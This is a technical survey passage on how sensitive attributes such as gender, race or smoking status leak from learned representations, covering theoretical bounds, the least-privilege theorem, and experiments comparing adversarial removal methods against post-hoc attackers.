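In the earlier table of 900 customers, 75% of men and 33% of women had code A, and the rest had code B. The distance is half of 0.417 + 0.417, or 0.417, so the best possible balanced accuracy is about 71%, which the simple attacker described there already reached.

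Nobody can calculate this sum for a typical neural encoder, because it needs the probability of every possible code in each group. Jovanović and colleagues restrict the encoder to a short list of codes so that they can count how often each one occurs in each group, and they build certificates on those counts.

### How harmless coordinates can add up to a leak

The condition applies to the whole code, not to each coordinate separately. Suppose the public part is three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the attribute is their parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd).

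| Attribute | Possible codes, equally likely |
|---|---|
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Odd | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

In both groups, each bit is 1 half of the time and each pair of bits takes its four possible values equally often, so the groups have the same means, variances and covariances. The earlier code would have failed a check on pairs of coordinates, because $u$ and $v$ moved together for men and in opposite directions for women. This code passes that check, yet no bit string occurs in both groups, so the total variation distance is 1 and an attacker can always identify the group by counting the 1s.

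An attacker who trains a linear classifier on these codes learns nothing about the attribute, because both groups have the same average code. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, proves that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient to defeat such classifiers. After Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to real face codes, a linear attacker's balanced accuracy on gender was 48.0%, while a nonlinear attacker's was 96.0%.

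The information needed to recover the attribute can also come from outside the code. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two independent fair bits, a task label and a sensitive attribute. The code is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The code alone is independent of the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute. A privacy test should therefore give the attacker the code and any other information a real attacker might have.

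### What an attack can prove

The earlier rule that an attack gives a lower bound on leakage, and never an upper one, follows from the attacker's log loss. Suppose the attacker assigns probability $q(s\mid z)$ to each attribute value, while the true probability is $p(s\mid z)$. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(S\mid Z)]=H(S\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big].$$

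The last term measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(S\mid Z)$, the uncertainty that really remains, which gives

$$I(S;Z)\ \ge\ H(S)-\text{average loss}.$$

For example, gender in a balanced population carries one bit of uncertainty. If an attacker's average loss is 0.6 bits, the code must contain at least 0.4 bits about gender. If the loss is one bit, the code must contain at least zero bits, which is true of any code. The three-bit code contains the whole attribute, but a linear attacker still has a loss of exactly one bit, all of it due to the poor choice of classifier.

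*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives encrypted messages as an extreme case. They have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an interceptor without the key can't read them. People rely on encryption because there are good reasons to think nobody can break it in a feasible time. When one classifier fails to recover the sensitive attribute from a split code, there is no comparable reason to think the next one will fail too.

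### Codes that identify people

The bank needs a code that identifies its customers, and this alone rules out perfect privacy for gender. Each person has one recorded gender, so a code that determines identity also determines gender. Öztürk and colleagues point out that such a code leaves no uncertainty about gender, whereas a code independent of gender would leave all of the original uncertainty.

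*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that a code with no information about an attribute $S$ can carry at most $H(X\mid S)$ bits about the input $X$. This quantity is the average uncertainty about the input that remains once the attribute is known.

Suppose the bank has 1,024 equally likely customers, half of them women. Identifying one takes 10 bits, and gender accounts for one of them, so a code that hides gender can carry at most 9. The encoder could reach that limit by pairing each man with a different woman and giving each pair its own code. The bank could then tell each customer apart from everyone except their partner, and the code would reveal nothing about gender. If a code carried more than 9 bits, it would leak at least the excess as information about gender.

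So perfect identification and perfect hiding are incompatible, but in principle a small loss of identification could be enough for perfect hiding. The pairs are hard to find, however. The bank could list them for customers it knows, but an encoder for strangers would have to match every man's face with a woman's consistently across different photographs of the same person.

The identity argument doesn't rule out protecting people outside the attacker's labelled set. If the bank gave customers random account numbers, anyone with the customer list could look up the gender behind each number. But an attacker who knew only the genders behind a thousand other numbers would learn nothing about a new customer's gender from their number.

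### What the task gives away by itself

A code that contains only the correct task label $Y$ can still reveal a sensitive attribute $S$. Stadler and colleagues use the term *fundamental leakage* for whatever an attacker can infer about $S$ from $Y$ alone.

Suppose a clinic's app sends codes of lung scans to a server, which predicts whether each patient has a certain disease. Half of the patients have it. The sensitive attribute is smoking, and 80% of patients with the disease smoke, compared with 30% of the others. In a group of 1,000 patients:

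| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No disease | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| All patients | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Without any information, the best guess is "smoker", which is right 55% of the time. An attacker who knows the diagnosis guesses "smoker" for patients with the disease and "non-smoker" for the rest, and is right for 750 patients, or 75%. The gain is $\log_2(0.75/0.55)$, or about 0.45 bits. Changing the encoder can't prevent this gain as long as the server gets the right diagnosis.

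People who share a code may not expect such inferences. In LFWA+, a set of face photographs labelled with many attributes, Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "attractive" and "male". A user who agreed only to an attractiveness rating would also reveal some information about gender. For the bank, the task label is the customer's identity, so the fundamental leakage includes gender in full.

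### The least-privilege theorem

Since nobody can avoid fundamental leakage, a designer might aim for a code that reveals nothing more. Earlier researchers had proposed this goal and called it *least privilege*, after the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Stadler and colleagues were the first to define it formally.

They began with a stricter version, in which the code must not help an attacker guess any attribute other than the task label. This fails for a trivial reason. There is always some attribute that is almost identical to the label, and a code that is useful for one is useful for the other. Their main definition therefore gives the attacker the label for free. A code satisfies least privilege with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $S$,

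$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } S \text{ from } Y \text{ alone}]}\ \le\ 2^{\gamma}.$$

In the clinic, $\gamma=0$ would mean that an attacker with both the code and the diagnosis is still right about smoking at most 75% of the time. With $\gamma=0.1$, the limit rises to about 80%. The same limit on relative gain must also hold for age, ethnicity and anything else about the patient, including attributes the designer hasn't considered.

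The theorem assumes what Stadler and colleagues call a *strictly positive posterior*, meaning that every input has a nonzero chance of having each label. They consider this realistic when labels contain errors or are subjective, as when two people disagree about whether someone in a photograph is smiling. Under this assumption, a code that satisfies least privilege with parameter $\gamma$ cannot carry more than $\gamma$ bits about the task. The result holds whether the designer measures usefulness by mutual information or by the gain in guessing the label. A useful code must therefore leak something beyond the label, and it must reveal some attribute at least as well as it reveals the task.

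The proof uses *maximal leakage*, which is the largest gain that the code gives an attacker about any attribute of the input. Issa and colleagues had found a formula for it:

$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Z)=\log_2\sum_z\max_x\Pr[Z=z\mid X=x].$$

For each code $z$, this takes the probability that the input most likely to produce $z$ does so, then adds up these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. An encoder that gives everyone the same code scores $\log_2 1=0$. An encoder without randomness that uses $k$ different codes scores $\log_2 k$.

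If the attacker knows the label, the maximum covers only inputs that could have that label. By assumption, every input could have every label, so knowing the label excludes no inputs and the sum stays the same. The attacker's largest gain beyond the label is therefore the full maximal leakage. The code's information about the task can't exceed the maximal leakage either, because the task label is itself an attribute of the input, so limiting the attacker's gain to $\gamma$ also limits the code's information about the task to $\gamma$.

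#### What kind of attribute must leak

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be of no interest to anyone. Suppose an encoder outputs 0 for half of 1,000 equally likely photographs and 1 for the other half. Its maximal leakage is one bit, and one attribute that leaks this much is the identity of the photograph. The code doubles an attacker's chance of guessing the photograph from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. That counts as one bit, just as raising the chance of guessing gender from 50% to 100% would.

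Oddly, the formula also doesn't depend on the amount of label noise, as long as there is some. If the one-bit code always equals the task label, releasing the code reveals nothing beyond the label, and the formula gives zero. If one label in a million is wrong at random, the formula gives a full bit. Yet this difference would change an attacker's accuracy at guessing gender by at most one in a million. It could double the attacker's chance of guessing an attribute correctly only if that attribute was almost impossible to guess in the first place. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against the promise to reveal "nothing else", but weak evidence that a particular code reveals gender.

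If the label is a fixed function of the input, the assumption fails and least privilege is possible. The phone can compute the label and send only that. This protects everything except what the label reveals, but the server no longer receives a code it can reuse for other tasks. Hiding gender wouldn't help the bank either, since identity already reveals it.

Stadler and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest that a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off, but this would fall short of what earlier researchers had promised. They also prove that local differential privacy implies least privilege, so the same limit on usefulness applies to both.

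#### The experiments on faces

Stadler and colleagues also tested whether ordinary attributes leak. They chose 12 attributes from LFWA+, mostly subjective, such as "smiling" and "oval face", and trained a network to predict each in turn. The attacker received the correct task label and the output of the network's last hidden layer, which should be the layer most specific to the task. The attack used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and a labelled set of about 20% of the 13,143 photographs.

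For each pair of task and attribute, they compared two gains: how much the code improved the attacker's guess of the attribute beyond what the task label allowed, and how much it improved the prediction of the task over the majority guess. For every task, the attacker's gain was larger than the task's gain for at least one attribute. Codes from the "smiling" network helped the attacker guess whether a person was labelled "white", and codes from the "oval face" network revealed a lot about gender.

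They then retrained each network with gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute then leaked less, but each time they found another attribute whose leakage exceeded the code's usefulness for the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect, because suppressing one leak increased another.

The result was similar for a different network, for earlier layers and for hospital records. The leaks were not necessarily all large, because the comparison depends on how common each label is. If 90% of photographs have the same task label, even a perfect code gains only $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, so a modest leak of another attribute can exceed that gain. The experiments show that the leaking attributes can be ones people care about, such as race and gender, which the theorem alone could not show.

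### Hiding one chosen attribute

Hiding a single attribute, such as gender or smoking status, is much easier. In *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) worked out when a release can be independent of one attribute and still carry information about the data.

In their example, a record takes one of four values. The chance that a person has the private attribute is 30%, 80%, 50% or 40%, depending on the value, and 46.25% overall. The encoder sees only the record and releases one of three codes, sometimes choosing at random. Each code stands for a mixture of two values:

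| Code | Records behind it | Chance of the private attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% first value, 32.5% second | 46.25% |
| 2 | 18.75% first value, 81.25% third | 46.25% |
| 3 | 15.6% second value, 84.4% fourth | 46.25% |

Each value of the attribute has the same chance under every code, so an attacker learns nothing about the attribute from the code. But the codes still carry 0.91 of the record's 1.75 bits of information.

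Such a mixture exists whenever two different mixes of records have the same attribute probabilities. This is always true when the data have more possible values than the attribute, as photographs do compared with gender. However, the designer needs to know the exact probabilities, and the result covers only data with a finite number of values. Rassouli and Gündüz show that if the data and the attribute are correlated and jointly normal, any code independent of the attribute is also independent of the data, unless the encoder can see the attribute as well. An encoder that sees the attribute can subtract the part of the data that the attribute predicts.

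The code must also be useful for the task. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) point out in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* that a constant code always satisfies the privacy condition but is useless. For a code to be both private and useful, the mixtures must have the same attribute probabilities but different task probabilities.

#### The price when task and attribute are related

In the clinic, the task and the attribute are related, so hiding smoking costs accuracy. *PASS* (2025) gives a limit that a designer can calculate before training. For a single useful attribute $Y$, it is

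$$I(Z;Y)\ \le\ I(Z;S)+H(Y\mid S).$$

If the code contains no information about smoking, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is the uncertainty about the disease that remains once smoking is known, which is 0.81 bits here. The disease has one bit of uncertainty in total, so the code must lose at least 0.19 bits of information about it.

Making the code independent of smoking limits accuracy, because the server must then predict disease equally often for smokers and non-smokers. In fact, 72.7% of smokers have the disease, compared with 22.2% of non-smokers. The error rates in the two groups must therefore add up to at least the difference, 50.5 percentage points, whatever the shared rate of positive predictions is.

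Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound that also covers partial hiding. Let $\mathrm{Adv}$ be the best attacker's advantage, which equals the total variation distance between the two groups' codes. As long as $\mathrm{Adv}$ is at most $d_{JS}^2$,

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\Big)^2$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ are the error rates on the task in the two groups. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* $d_{JS}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the true task labels differ between the groups. The proof compares the true labels with the predictions. The predictions can't differ between groups by more than the codes do, so if the true labels differ by more than that, errors must account for the rest.

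For the clinic, with smoking fully hidden, this bound gives a combined error of at least 9.7 percentage points, which is much weaker than the 50.5 points found directly. If smokers and non-smokers had the disease equally often, the bound would be zero, so it would not imply any loss of accuracy. This is compatible with the least-privilege theorem, because a code can hide smoking and still reveal something else.

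#### How well adversarial training did

Zhao and colleagues also compared nine methods on two datasets. On Adult, a set of census records, the methods had to predict income while hiding gender, age or education. On UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, they had to predict gender while hiding age or ethnicity. No method achieved both perfect hiding and perfect accuracy, but adversarial methods gave the best trade-off. Gradient reversal hid the attributes well and trained stably, whereas maximising the adversary's entropy reduced accuracy much more when the privacy weight was large. The two methods based on differential privacy either lost a lot of accuracy or added too little noise to hide the attribute, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were designed for a different kind of protection.

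The study also reports a guaranteed minimum error for any attacker, but the way it calculates this number undermines the guarantee. The theorem behind it states that every attacker who has only the code must be wrong with probability at least

$$\frac{H^*}{2\log_2(6/H^*)}$$

where $H^*$ is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the code is known. Even for a balanced attribute and a perfectly private code, this guarantees an error of only 19%, when the true figure is 50%. Nobody knows $H^*$ for a trained encoder, so Zhao and colleagues substituted the loss of the best attacker they had found. That loss can only overestimate $H^*$, so a weak attacker makes the guarantee look better than it is.

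Stadler and colleagues later repeated the census experiment with the same network and the entropy method. They trained the network to predict income, then tried to recover age, education, race and sex from its code. For two of these four attributes, the attacker's gain over guessing from the income label alone was larger than the code's gain in predicting income.

#### Hidden without the label, exposed with it

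He and colleagues prove that if a code is independent of an attribute related to the task but still informative about the task, anyone who knows the task label can learn something about the attribute from the code. The clinic's best one-bit code, for example, is 1 for everyone with the disease and for 227 of the 350 healthy non-smokers, and 0 for everyone else, so anyone known to be healthy whose code is 1 must be a non-smoker.

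| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, code 1 | 400 | 100 |
| No disease, code 1 | 0 | 227 |
| No disease, code 0 | 150 | 123 |

About 73% of smokers and 73% of non-smokers have code 1, so the code alone reveals nothing about smoking. The code correctly predicts whether a patient has the disease for 773 of the 1,000 patients. But an attacker who knows that a patient with code 1 is healthy can be certain that the patient doesn't smoke. With both the code and the diagnosis, the attacker can correctly infer smoking status for 777 patients, compared with 750 from the diagnosis alone.

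He and colleagues found a similar problem in codes for 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with about 89% balanced accuracy.

After He and colleagues applied LEACE, an attacker with only the code was worse at telling who had a tube than one with only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still use the codes to do so. The first comparison alone might have misled a designer into concluding that the code added no leakage.

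Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the average codes of patients with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis, but doesn't hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. With TC-LEACE, linear classifiers regained most of the task accuracy they had lost under LEACE, with similar leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. Like LEACE, it offers no guarantee against nonlinear attackers.

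## Experiments that train a new attacker on the finished code

Designers who use adversarial training can measure leakage by the accuracy of the training adversary, without a separate test. A final accuracy near 50% for a two-valued attribute makes the code look safe, but it is weak evidence that other classifiers would also fail, because the encoder was trained to defeat that particular one.

In a better test, designers run the basic attack described earlier on their own system after training. They freeze the encoder, run labelled examples through it and train a new classifier, the *post-hoc attacker*, on the resulting codes. They then compare its accuracy with chance to see how much sensitive information leaks, and with the training adversary's accuracy to see how misleading the training figures were.

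Freezing the encoder makes the attacker's job easier, because the codes no longer change while the classifier learns. Real attackers have the same advantage, since stolen codes don't change either.

### Author traits in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on encoders for tweets. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. The encoders were supposed to hide the author's race, gender or age group (18–34, or 35 and over). The race labels were predictions based on the author's location and on whether the wording resembled African American or Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this made race unusually easy to infer from the text.

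The experiment used balanced data, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and encoders trained with gradient reversal. The new attacker, trained after the encoders were finished, had the same architecture as the training adversary and learned from the same tweets, so any gap in accuracy between the two could not come from a bigger network or more data.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Training adversary's distance from 50% | Task accuracy, before and after |
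|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Measured by the adversary used in training, removal was nearly complete in three of the four cases, but a new attacker trained on the finished code still scored 6 to 13 points above chance. Adversarial training removed about three fifths of the attacker's advantage over chance in the best case (race, with the emoji task) and about a sixth in the worst (gender).

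The 56% accuracy is for a single tweet, and an attacker who holds many codes from one person can do better. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by one author would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on the same author's tweets are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower.

The 56% figure is also too low for new text. The attacker's accuracy was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

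Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a public encoder trained to predict emojis from 1.2 billion tweets without any attempt to hide information. An attacker predicted race from its codes with 84.7% accuracy, about as well as a network they trained to predict race directly (83.9%).

### Seven datasets and two removal methods

A year later, Song and Shmatikov tested adversarial training and the information penalty on images, text and medical records. Their post-hoc attacker also had the same architecture as the training adversary. In each cell of the table, the first number is the attacker's accuracy on the hidden attribute, and the number in brackets is accuracy on the task.

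| Dataset: task, hidden attribute | Majority guess | No removal | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: mortality risk, age | 16.00 (66.31) | 32.52 (84.33) | 32.00 (80.16) | 26.60 (82.63) |
| UTKFace: gender, race | 42.52 (52.27) | 62.18 (90.38) | 53.28 (90.15) | 53.30 (88.15) |
| FaceScrub: gender, identity | 1.42 (53.53) | 33.65 (98.77) | 30.23 (97.90) | 10.61 (97.66) |
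| Places365: indoors or outdoors, type of scene | 1.37 (56.16) | 31.03 (91.41) | 12.56 (90.84) | 2.29 (89.82) |
| Twitter: age, author | 6.93 (45.17) | 38.46 (76.22) | 34.27 (57.97) | not tested |
| Yelp: review score, author | 15.88 (42.56) | 33.09 (57.81) | 27.32 (56.79) | not tested |
| PIPA: identity, same photograph | 68.50 (7.67) | 87.95 (77.34) | 69.96 (52.02) | 82.02 (29.64) |

Removal came closest to working on Places365. With the information penalty, the attacker identified the type of scene 2.29% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would be right 1.37% of the time. Task accuracy fell by less than two points. On the logarithmic scale introduced earlier, the penalty reduced leakage from 4.5 bits to 0.7. Adversarial training reduced it only to 3.2 bits.

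On FaceScrub, adversarial training barely affected how accurately the attacker identified the person in the picture. The information penalty cut the attacker's accuracy by two thirds and lowered task performance by about one point, but the attacker was still more than seven times as accurate as always guessing the most common person.

In other experiments, the defenses greatly reduced task performance. On Twitter, adversarial training lowered task performance by 18 points and the attacker's by only 4. On PIPA, the information penalty cut task accuracy from 77.34% to 29.64%, and the attacker could still tell whether two heads came from the same photograph 82.02% of the time. Adversarial training nearly hid this but lowered task accuracy by 25 points.

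Xie and colleagues had earlier reported much less leakage from the health records. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the earlier study's attacker, a logistic regression model that was weaker than the network the encoder had trained against.

#### Translating the codes first

Song and Shmatikov then improved the attack. The attacker uses their own labelled examples to train a separate, unprotected network to recognise the hidden attribute. They also run these examples through the protected encoder, so each example has one code from each network. They then train a small translator to turn the protected code into the unprotected one, and a classifier to predict the attribute from the translation.

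Translating the protected code raised the accuracy of naming people in FaceScrub after adversarial training from 30.23% to 40.37%. (The paper prints the gain as 12.24 points, but its own figures differ by 10.14.) On Places365, accuracy rose from 12.56% to 19.71%. Translation can't add information about the person, because it starts from the same protected code, so the extra accuracy must come from information that the direct attack had failed to use.

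The FaceScrub result is higher than the 33.65% for the code with no removal, which Song and Shmatikov attacked only directly. Their direct attack was therefore well short of the best possible one, and the higher result is not evidence that adversarial training made the code leak more.

Codes trained with the information penalty resisted translation better. Translation raised the attacker's accuracy from 10.61% to 16.40% on FaceScrub, and from 2.29% to 3.10% on Places365. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the method discarding detail about the whole input, which leaves less to translate.

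#### Which layer the code comes from

Designers usually remove the attribute from a network's last layer, but a system might share the output of an earlier one. Song and Shmatikov tried adversarial training at each layer of the FaceScrub network, then reused the layers to build identity classifiers. After removal at the last layer, classifiers built on the earlier layers still beat one trained from scratch by up to 7 points.

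Removal at the first layer prevented nearly all of this. At a moderate strength, it lowered accuracy on gender by 1.7 points, but at twice that strength it lowered accuracy by 45 points. A small change in settings could therefore ruin performance on the task.

### Newer methods under the same test

Klein and Nabi report much better results from splitting the code and training it with focal entropy. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object in 20 broader groups. The public part of the code should reveal the group but not the kind. It gave 82% accuracy on the group, and a new attacker got 16% on the kind. Klein and Nabi give 1% as the ideal attacker accuracy, since there are 100 kinds.

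The code cannot meet that ideal if it must also reveal the group. Each group contains five kinds, so anyone who knows the group can guess the kind correctly 20% of the time. With the group predicted correctly 82% of the time, a random guess within it would be right 16.4% of the time. The attacker did no better than this, so the need to reveal the group can account for all the measured leakage.

Another experiment used CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to predict visible attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses, and the sensitive attribute was identity. Without an adversarial term, an attacker could identify the person 75.1% of the time. An adversarial term based on ordinary entropy reduced this to 6.1%, and one based on focal entropy reduced it to 0.7%, while task accuracy stayed at about 90%.

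An attacker with roughly twice the capacity reached 0.9%, still more than nine times better than chance, which is below 0.1%. Some of that advantage is unavoidable because the visible attributes narrow down who the person might be. Klein and Nabi acknowledge that no such test can guarantee protection against every attacker.

#### A comparison across methods

Papers often test their methods on different data with different attackers, so their results are hard to compare. The benchmark *DECO-Bench* (Askari, Lyu and Sharma, 2024) tests three methods with the same procedure. The methods output synthetic images instead of codes. An image generator learns to redraw a face so that race is hidden but age and gender remain. A new classifier then learns to predict race from the redrawn images and is tested on real photographs.

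One method uses an adversary, a second adds a learned mask that switches off parts of the network, and a third moves the codes of different racial groups closer together. Askari and colleagues treat 20% as chance level because there are five groups.

| Dataset and method | Training adversary | New classifier | New classifier, more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, adversary | 19.3% | 41.6% | 46.2% |
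| FairFace, adversary and mask | 14.2% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| FairFace, pulling groups together | none | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| FairFace, real images | none | 50.1% | 55.9% |
| UTKFace, adversary | 13.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| UTKFace, adversary and mask | 7.7% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| UTKFace, pulling groups together | none | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| UTKFace, real images | none | 72.3% | 75.8% |

The training adversary's result again gave a false impression of safety. Its score of 7.7% on UTKFace is no better evidence of privacy than 20% would be, because a classifier can score that low by always predicting a small group or by making consistent errors that an attacker could exploit.

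However, the leak on UTKFace is smaller than a comparison with 20% suggests, because the groups are not equally common. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment on the same dataset, always guessing the most common group gave the right answer 42.5% of the time.

No method was consistently best. Pulling groups together gave the worst result on FairFace with the smaller set of images and the best with the larger one. In other combinations of training and test data, adding images changed the new classifier's accuracy by as much as 17 points, sometimes up and sometimes down, so differences of a few points are too small to rank methods.

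The results are also weak evidence of how the same methods would work on codes. The text prompt named the person's race, and training changed fewer than 5% of the generator's parameters. Askari and colleagues think the unchanged parts rebuilt the hidden information from the prompt and the original image.

### Why the attribute survives

#### The training adversary is too weak or too slow

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce leakage by strengthening the adversary. They enlarged it from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000, gave it more weight, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the emoji task. With ten, the encoder could not learn the main task.

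With a 5,000-unit adversary, however, the attacker predicted age slightly more accurately (60.2%) than with no adversary (59.4%). Song and Shmatikov likewise found that giving the adversary more weight increased leakage on UTKFace and Yelp. They suggest that the adversary may have come to dominate training.

Elazar and Goldberg found that race, gender and age could be recovered even from the codes of tweets used to train the encoder. They trained attackers on 90% of those codes and tested them on the remaining 10%, and accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. If the encoder had overfitted, hiding these attributes only in its training examples, accuracy should have been near 50%, so overfitting does not explain the leak.

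A recent result from biology suggests that the problem is speed. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, laboratory platform and each sample's source study. Their aim was to make its predictions hold up across studies, not to protect privacy. The adversary, a network with several layers, took five training steps in each round, while the encoder took two.

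A logistic regression trained on the finished code could still recover a considerable amount of information about the sensitive attributes, even though the adversary's error had risen and then levelled off during training, which suggested they had been removed. Strengthening the adversarial term usually reduced this leakage, but not steadily and never to zero.

Paul and colleagues mention the adversary's limited capacity as a possible cause. That seems unlikely to be the only cause, since logistic regression is a much simpler classifier than their adversary. Logistic regression had the advantage of training on a fixed representation, whereas the adversary had to keep relearning where the encoder had moved the information.

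Methods that remove only linear patterns have a different weakness, which *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, October 2026) measured directly. The study investigated what medical AI models use beyond the features that doctors look at. Its method takes the code of a full record and deletes the directions that correlate strongly with the code of the doctors' version.

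They tested it on artificial pairs of images in which they had set the strength of several patterns, so they knew what each code should contain. The table shows how much of the variation in one pattern's strength could be predicted by a regression, which is like a classifier but predicts a number instead of a category. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

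| Regression | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.890 | 0.051 |
| Quadratic (also uses products of coordinates) | 0.960 | 0.818 |

A designer who ran only the linear test would conclude that the pattern had nearly vanished. The two-number code described earlier has the same weakness. In real hospital records, psychiatric codes also became harder to recover with linear models but remained substantially recoverable with nonlinear ones.

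A stricter variant stopped both regressions from recovering the pattern. But the resulting code was almost empty, and neither regression could recover any of the other patterns either.

#### The attribute and the task use the same features

In *Interpreting Disparate Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Adversarial Learning via Attribute Correlation* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied why adversarial training works for some pairs of attributes and fails for others. They tested 22 pairs, such as predicting heavy makeup while hiding gender, on two sets of face photographs. To measure leakage, they divided the new attacker's advantage over chance by that of a classifier trained without any privacy term. A score of 0 means no leakage, and 1 means adversarial training did not reduce leakage at all.

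They also measured how far two attributes depend on the same features. They trained an autoencoder whose coordinates were meant to be independent, and then a simple classifier for each attribute on top of it. If $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the weights that the two classifiers give to the coordinates, the overlap is

$$\frac{W_a\cdot W_b}{\lVert W_a\rVert^2}.$$

The overlap is large when both classifiers use the same coordinates in the same way. It was about 0.7 for makeup and gender. Some overlaps were less intuitive, such as the one between smiling and makeup, which was above 0.6.

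Across the attribute pairs, overlap correlated positively with leakage (0.58) and negatively with task accuracy (−0.63). For makeup and gender, task accuracy fell by about 10%, and gender leaked much more than in the smiling and gender pair.

These results came from training data in which every combination of the two attributes was equally common. The attributes were therefore statistically independent, so in theory the encoder could hide one without losing information about the other. It lost some anyway, because it had learned to recognise both from the same parts of the face.

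Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of skewed training data by varying the share of photographs that had exactly one of the two attributes, as when most people without makeup are men. At 75%, task accuracy hardly changed. At 86%, it dropped sharply and more of the hidden attribute leaked, even though the test photographs were balanced. The skew had less effect on pairs of attributes that already shared many features, such as makeup and gender.

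#### Nobody listed the attribute

Removal covers only the attributes that a designer lists. The networks that Song and Shmatikov trained on faces of a single race let an attacker infer race with 61% to 62% accuracy, compared with about 53% for a network trained on all races with race removed from its representation. Leaving an attribute out of the training data was less effective than including it and penalising the network for revealing it. Listing more attributes may not help, because Stadler and colleagues found that suppressing one attribute can make another leak more.

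#### Reconstruction rewards keeping it

Training a code to help rebuild the input can also keep the attribute in it, as Song and Shmatikov suspected was happening with the information penalty. Tello Ayala and colleagues found a clear case in a split model called VCCA-private. It learns one code for what two images have in common and a separate code for what is specific to each, then rebuilds each image from the common code and its own specific code. Its training does not penalise overlap between the codes. One pattern was identical in both images, so it belonged only in the common code. A linear regression recovered the pattern almost perfectly from the common code, scoring 0.990, but it also scored 0.879 on the first image's specific code.

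A second model, which penalised overlap and used task labels, gave mixed results. A pattern that was nearly the same in both images and mattered for the task went into the common code and left little trace in the image-specific code (0.068 with a linear regression and 0.096 with a quadratic one). Another pattern, which was identical in both images but irrelevant to the task, mostly ended up in the wrong code, scoring 0.402 in the image-specific code and 0.015 in the common one.

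## Removal methods compared on face recognition templates

Attributes are harder to remove from face recognition codes, or *templates*, than from most of the codes in the previous experiments. A template must keep enough detail to distinguish each person from thousands of others, and a code that determines identity also determines gender. By contrast, an encoder that only has to predict emojis can discard almost everything else about a tweet.

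The system compares two templates by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. It accepts the pair as the same person if the similarity is above a threshold $t$. Two rates describe how well this works:

$$\text{TMR}(t)=\Pr[\text{similarity}>t\mid\text{same person}],\qquad \text{FMR}(t)=\Pr[\text{similarity}>t\mid\text{different people}]$$

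The *true match rate* (TMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts, and the *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold for accepting a match lowers both, so a TMR means little without its FMR. Öztürk and colleagues found that templates from one removal method, DVPF, kept a TMR of 89.9% at an FMR of 10%, but only 51.5% at an FMR of 0.1%. A bank needs the stricter threshold, and all match rates below use it.

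### Inferring gender from lookalikes

By 2021, several groups had reported methods that hid gender in face templates with little loss of recognition accuracy. In the reported tests of PFRNet, a split autoencoder, classifiers got gender wrong 41% to 50% of the time. For PE-MIU, which cuts each template into blocks and stores them in random order, classifiers reportedly got gender right 45% to 52% of the time.

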